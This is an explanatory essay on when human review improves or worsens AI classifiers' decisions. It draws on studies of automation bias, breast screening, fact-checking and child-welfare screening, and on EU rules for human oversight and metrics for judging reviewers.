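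*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for methods that overrule a majority vote. The change in accuracy is "rescues" (wrong answers made right) minus "regressions" (right answers made wrong), divided by the number of cases. With two labels, every change is a rescue or a regression, so a reviewer improves accuracy if more than half of her changes are right. With three or more, she can also replace one wrong label with another.

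*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for c and f. In the experiment, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. People who thought the guidance came from an AI rejected it in 55% of cases when it was wrong and in 24% when it was right. They got 66% of the faces right, compared with 50% for the guidance.

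But if they treated a classifier that was right 90% of the time the same way, accuracy would fall to 74%. At those rates, review helps only if the classifier is right less than about 70% of the time, which is c / (c + f). People would probably defer more to a classifier they knew to be accurate, which would lower both c and f.

Some research on designing review leaves this problem out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, so c is 1, f is 0, and review can't do harm. It leaves imperfect reviewers to future work.

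### Better classifiers are harder to improve on

As a classifier gets more accurate, a reviewer has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The table shows how often a reviewer who fixes half of the mistakes can change correct outputs before she lowers accuracy.

| Classifier's accuracy | Mistakes per 10,000 cases | Largest share of right outputs she can wrongly change |
|---|---|---|
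| 80% | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.05% |

When a classifier is 99% accurate, human review improves its decisions only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one right output in 200. She may also catch a smaller share of the mistakes when they are this rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI becomes more accurate.

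Using a confidence threshold to send reviewers only the cases the classifier is least sure about can help. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate overall, but only 65% accurate on the fifth of cases it is least sure about and about 96% accurate on the rest. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes and wrongly changes 10% of the right outputs would lower overall accuracy to 86% if she reviewed every case. If she reviewed only the uncertain fifth, accuracy on those cases would rise to 76%, and overall accuracy to about 92%.

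This assumes that the reviewer does as well on uncertain cases as on others, but those cases may be hard for her too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

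### When one kind of error is worse

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a missed tumour is usually worse than a needless second appointment. In the earlier example, a platform's classifier flags 60 posts, 20 of them harmless. A reviewer who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong flags and 4 of the 40 correct ones reduces the number of mistakes by six, but she lets four harmful posts through. If a harmful post does more than 2.5 times as much damage as a wrongful removal, her review increases the total damage.

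In breast screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two people normally read each mammogram. Others arbitrate if the two disagree or, at some centres, whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI, using old mammograms from 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated. The table shows how arbitration changed sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who were cleared).

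| | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, human and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Sensitivity, two humans | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Specificity, human and AI | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Specificity, two humans | 91.3% | 96.5% |

With AI as the second reader, arbitration spared about 3,900 women a needless recall but led to about 117 more missed cancers. Overall accuracy rose from about 88% to 96%. But someone who thinks missing a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as a needless recall should prefer the decisions made before arbitration.

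The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had flagged. Sensitivity looks low throughout because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months later, and 80 of these 93 were found only between screenings or at the next one. Some of the AI's flags were also right by luck, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew. Even so, the AI gave its team a lead of almost 10 percentage points in sensitivity before arbitration, which fell to little more than one point afterwards.

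Human review can also filter out false alarms quickly. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra reading. Human readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of the extra readings took no longer than a routine one. Any cancers among the 1,290 women they didn't recall might take years to appear, so it is harder to know how many cancers the readers missed.

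### People and AI together

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

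| Human with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of human alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

As with trust, the answer depends on what human review is compared with. An organisation that already has a good classifier needs to know whether adding a person improves on it. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the loss was slightly larger (−0.27) when people chose between fixed options, as they do in classification.

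The averages combine tasks with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one study in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes.

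Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human review will do less to improve accuracy as classifiers overtake people at more tasks. But results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one system. The 2026 analysis also bases its comparison with AI alone on only 171 of its 1,955 results.

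### Automation bias

Reviewers correct fewer mistakes if they have automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over their own judgement or other evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a moderator ignores a threat that the classifier scored as harmless. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a moderator removes a harmless post because the classifier flagged it.

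In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong grade. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, so the 5 was too harsh, and 2 for others, so the 5 was too lenient. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' own grades and the fair grade.

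| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had made it. The raw difference was 0.20 points (14%), and Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. For grades that were too lenient, they found no significant difference, though that estimate is much less precise.

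The label matters less than the error that remained under either one. The answers were already marked, yet teachers removed only about half of a harsh error, even when they thought a colleague had made it. They had little at stake, since taking part earned a €0.50 donation to charity, but real grading is also harder and often hurried.

Most teachers did not think highly of AI grading, and their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Organisations therefore can't assume that sceptical reviewers will be careful.

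It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios. Because every suggested grade was wrong, the experiment measured only how well teachers correct mistakes, not how often they would make a fair grade worse. It therefore doesn't show whether their review would make an AI's grading better or worse overall.

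People don't always defer to AI more than to other people. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment with faces, participants followed wrong guidance for 17.9 of 40 faces when they thought it came from an AI and for 16.7 when they thought it came from humans. This difference could be due to chance.

### Fact-checkers who relied on AI too little

Reviewers can also do badly by relying on a classifier too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading AI model at the time. They could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

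People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it every time. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. That would have been sensible if they had then accepted its answer, but they still overruled it too often.

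The main cause was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people weighted their own information correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they weighted the AI's estimate correctly. Persuading these fact-checkers to trust the AI more would therefore have improved accuracy very little.

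In a second experiment, participants judged statements under several arrangements:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly worse than using the AI alone. Letting people decide only when the AI had low confidence gave the best results. In those cases, showing them the AI's estimate made almost no difference, presumably because a low-confidence estimate provides little information.

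Agarwal and colleagues then predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would leave 14% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above the model alone.

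Even that small benefit may be overstated. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the new model disagreed with the official answer and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model may therefore make fewer than half as many real mistakes as its score suggests.

The participants were amateurs, but experts can also underuse AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI predictions to radiologists didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An earlier version of the paper concludes that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI.

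### When screeners knew more than the algorithm

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the algorithm has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the riskiest "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to close these without an investigation.

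For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports shown on the screen as mandatory, compared with 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

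This evidence is strong in one respect, because the workers were making real decisions and didn't know that anyone would study their response to the fault. But they still investigated most of the reports that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. "Wrong" here means different from the score the model should have given, and that score may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety. A worker can also have good reasons to close a report with a correct high score, so the formula for accuracy doesn't apply directly.

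De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information helped. Workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw only the facts the model used, and they made smaller changes to the worst forecasts than to the others. New workers who have always had a score to look at may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

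### Radiologists with and without AI

Some of the best results for people and AI together come from a Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

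| | Radiologists with AI | Radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers (those found between screenings) could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with AI was not substantially worse. AI also reduced reading workload by 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

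The trial shows that AI improves radiologists' screening. It doesn't show whether radiologists improve on AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. If AI alone would have caught 85% of cancers with the same specificity, the radiologists made the results worse, and if it would have caught 75%, they made them better.

Other studies have measured AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 NHS mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, and the human caught 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3%, compared with 95.2%). Vaccaro and colleagues found that human involvement tends to make results worse when the AI is better than the human, as it was here at finding cancer.

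The review of mammography studies also describes ScreenTrustCAD, the trial that comes closest to measuring what a radiologist adds. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, though the margins of error overlap. These figures leave out false alarms, so radiologists contribute more than this if they also clear many of the AI's false alarms, as the NHS arbitrators did.

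## What would make human review worth trusting?

Human review deserves trust if reviewers correct many of a classifier's mistakes and overturn few of its correct decisions. European law requires human review of many automated decisions, but rarely requires organisations to show that their reviewers do this. Organisations could publish figures on their reviewers' performance, although any single figure can be misleading.

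### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. One exception is when a person has explicitly consented, but they can still ask for a human to intervene.

The article doesn't specify how thorough that human has to be. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) quotes European guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and British guidance that a decision still counts as automated if someone has merely "rubberstamped" it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain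 that a loan decision can count as automated if the bank based it decisively on the score, even when an employee had the power to decide otherwise.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that this would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the change.

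The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's abilities and working conditions. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" uses, and the European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

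These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them six days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

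Content moderation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't decide them by automated means alone. But staff only have to supervise the decisions, so software may still propose an answer for a person to confirm. Platforms can also keep removing posts automatically, because this rule covers only the complaints.

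### Why Green thinks such rules can do harm

Green examined 41 laws and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely.

Green argues that people can't do what policies requiring human review expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He adds that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

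Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

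A reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders, not the officers, had chosen to use it.

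Green therefore proposes that a government agency justify both the algorithm and the planned human review before using either. The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, such as, in Green's view, facial recognition by police. For other uses, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people would decide alone. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

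The agency would test how people use the algorithm in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

Green is generally too pessimistic about reviewers. On tasks that people did better than AI, people working with AI have outperformed either alone, and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores. But his proposal still works if reviewers sometimes succeed, because it only requires evidence that they do so in a particular job. A harder problem is that staff may be more careful in a laboratory than after a year of routine work, and Green wants agencies to keep monitoring reviewers for reasons like this. His procedure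 could also delay a good algorithm while an agency continues to make poor decisions without it.

Langer, Baum and Laux, writing for In-Mind, share Green's concern about false reassurance. They warn that just having a human involved can make people trust an AI system more, even if the human improves nothing. The court experiments support this warning.

They also call the AI Act's approach "empirically naïve", partly because it focuses on reducing risk and neglects other things reviewers could do, such as explaining a decision or hearing a challenge to it. They think an organisation should decide what its reviewers are for before designing the job. For example, if a hospital employs a doctor mainly to explain an AI's diagnoses, it should check whether patients understand their diagnoses better, as well as how many errors she corrects.

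### Warning reviewers about automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see several problems with it.

A provider might try to comply with Article 14 just by adding a warning to the instructions. Such a warning did little to reduce overreliance in the experiments with shapes and photos. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely.

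The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen where reviewers see the output, but the deployer trains them, sets their workload and decides whether they answer for mistakes. The AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers must also address it, because Article 26 requires them to provide competent and well-supported reviewers, but a court might disagree.

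Automation bias would be difficult to prove, because a reviewer who approves a wrong output may have made the same mistake independently. An expert would need to look for a pattern over many decisions, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

The expert may also not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that its provider considers fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that the numbers are too small to show unfairness. Her decision to let the result stand would look the same whether she had thought about it or deferred to the system.

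The law is also one-sided, because it addresses the risk of accepting wrong outputs but not the risk of rejecting right ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human errors to protect human autonomy. If so, that choice hurts qualified applicants whom the classifier accepts and a reviewer turns down.

### Authority, knowledge, attention and motive

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of this criticism but note that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

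| What the reviewer needs | How it can be missing | What an organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The organisation ignores her objections | Let her override outputs or stop the system |
| Knowledge of the case and the system | She has a few seconds and sees only a score | Show her the evidence, and train her on real errors |
| Control over her attention and actions | She is exhausted, or the job is too dull to concentrate on | Limit her workload and vary her tasks |
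| The intention to do the job properly | She must correct unfairness but also meet a conflicting hiring goal | Give the two roles to different people |

If any of these is missing, review can become nominal, with a human present who can't or doesn't correct mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control make someone morally responsible. By that reasoning, a moderator who knows a post is harmless but has no permission to restore it isn't responsible for its removal. This supports Green's complaint that organisations blame reviewers for things they can't control.

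Reviewers' good intentions depend partly on how their organisation treats them. According to Sterz and colleagues, reviewers may avoid overruling the system if they must file a report each time, while those in badly designed jobs may overrule it just to feel "needed". In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

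Gaube and colleagues add that someone has to act on the patterns reviewers notice. In their example, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient and tells a clinical safety officer, who looks for similar errors. If there are many, the hospital can suspend the AI for the affected conditions. Australia's robo-debt scheme had no effective link between reviewing individual cases and acting on patterns of error.

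When two people share responsibility for review, each might leave the job to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. They also warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task and may gradually lose the expertise they need to review its decisions.

Neither framework measures whether reviewers who meet its conditions make better decisions. Radiologists seem to have the power, expertise and motive to use AI predictions well, but in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Sterz and colleagues could reply that those radiologists lacked sufficient knowledge of how to weigh the predictions. But if "sufficient" means whatever is needed to succeed, an organisation has to measure its reviewers' results to find out whether they know enough.

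### Figures an organisation could publish

The simplest figure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Green reports that some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a low override rate may mean an inattentive reviewer or an accurate classifier, as in this invented example:

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
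|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Classifier's mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes that reviewers correct | 60 | 60 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 60% | 6% |
| Mistakes left after review | 50 | 950 |

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, as the American judges show. Reviewers given a target rate could meet it by changing outputs at random.

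An organisation could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. It would give reviewers cases with known answers but the wrong labels, and count how often they corrected them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of bags. The organisation would have to make sure that any planted errors that reviewers missed never affected a real person.

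Reviewers may do well on planted errors because the errors are too obvious or because they know they are being tested. Frequent tests also make errors more common, and so easier to spot. Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A reviewer who rejects every output would score 100%, so the organisation should also plant correct outputs and publish how many reviewers wrongly reject. Accuracy after review depends on both the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs rejected.

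Time per case can expose review that is too quick to be real, since no one can read a long loan application in two seconds. Organisations should publish the median as well as the average, because an average can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who approves 90 cases in two seconds each and spends five minutes on each of the other ten averages 32 seconds. A short time may also mean that a case was easy, and more time does not guarantee better review, as the people who decided first in Spillner and colleagues' experiment showed.

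The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 100 of the wrongful removals and win 50, the platform can truthfully announce that 99.5% of its removals stood, although 10% were mistakes. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that people are content. A high success rate might mean that the original decisions were poor or that the people hearing appeals are lenient. Appeals provide little information about harmful posts that stay up, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain.

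An audit of randomly chosen decisions avoids that last problem. Independent experts would judge each case without seeing the classifier's label or the reviewer's decision. The organisation could then publish the classifier's accuracy before and after review, which is the most direct measure of whether reviewers help. If the classifier is 99% accurate, though, a sample of 1,000 decisions contains only about ten of its mistakes, too few to estimate what share reviewers catch. Planted errors can supply enough mistakes for that estimate. The experts may disagree about disputed posts, and the organisation should publish how often they do.

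All of these figures can hide differences between groups. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, and an organisation could break down the other figures in the same way.

It is unclear whether publishing any of this would change people's trust. Participants in trust experiments have typically learned that a human was involved, but not how many errors the human caught. In the investment study, the belief that someone competent had checked the work was closely tied to credibility, and good figures might strengthen that belief. But a platform that reports catching 80% of planted errors also reveals that it missed the other 20%, and some users may never have thought about missed errors.

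If reviewers catch few errors, people should trust the review less once they know, so a fall in trust wouldn't necessarily be a failure. To test whether people respond this way, a researcher could tell one group that reviewers catch 90% of errors, tell another that they catch 40%, and give a third no figure. If the first two groups both trusted the review more than the third, publishing a figure would be reassuring people whether it was high or low.
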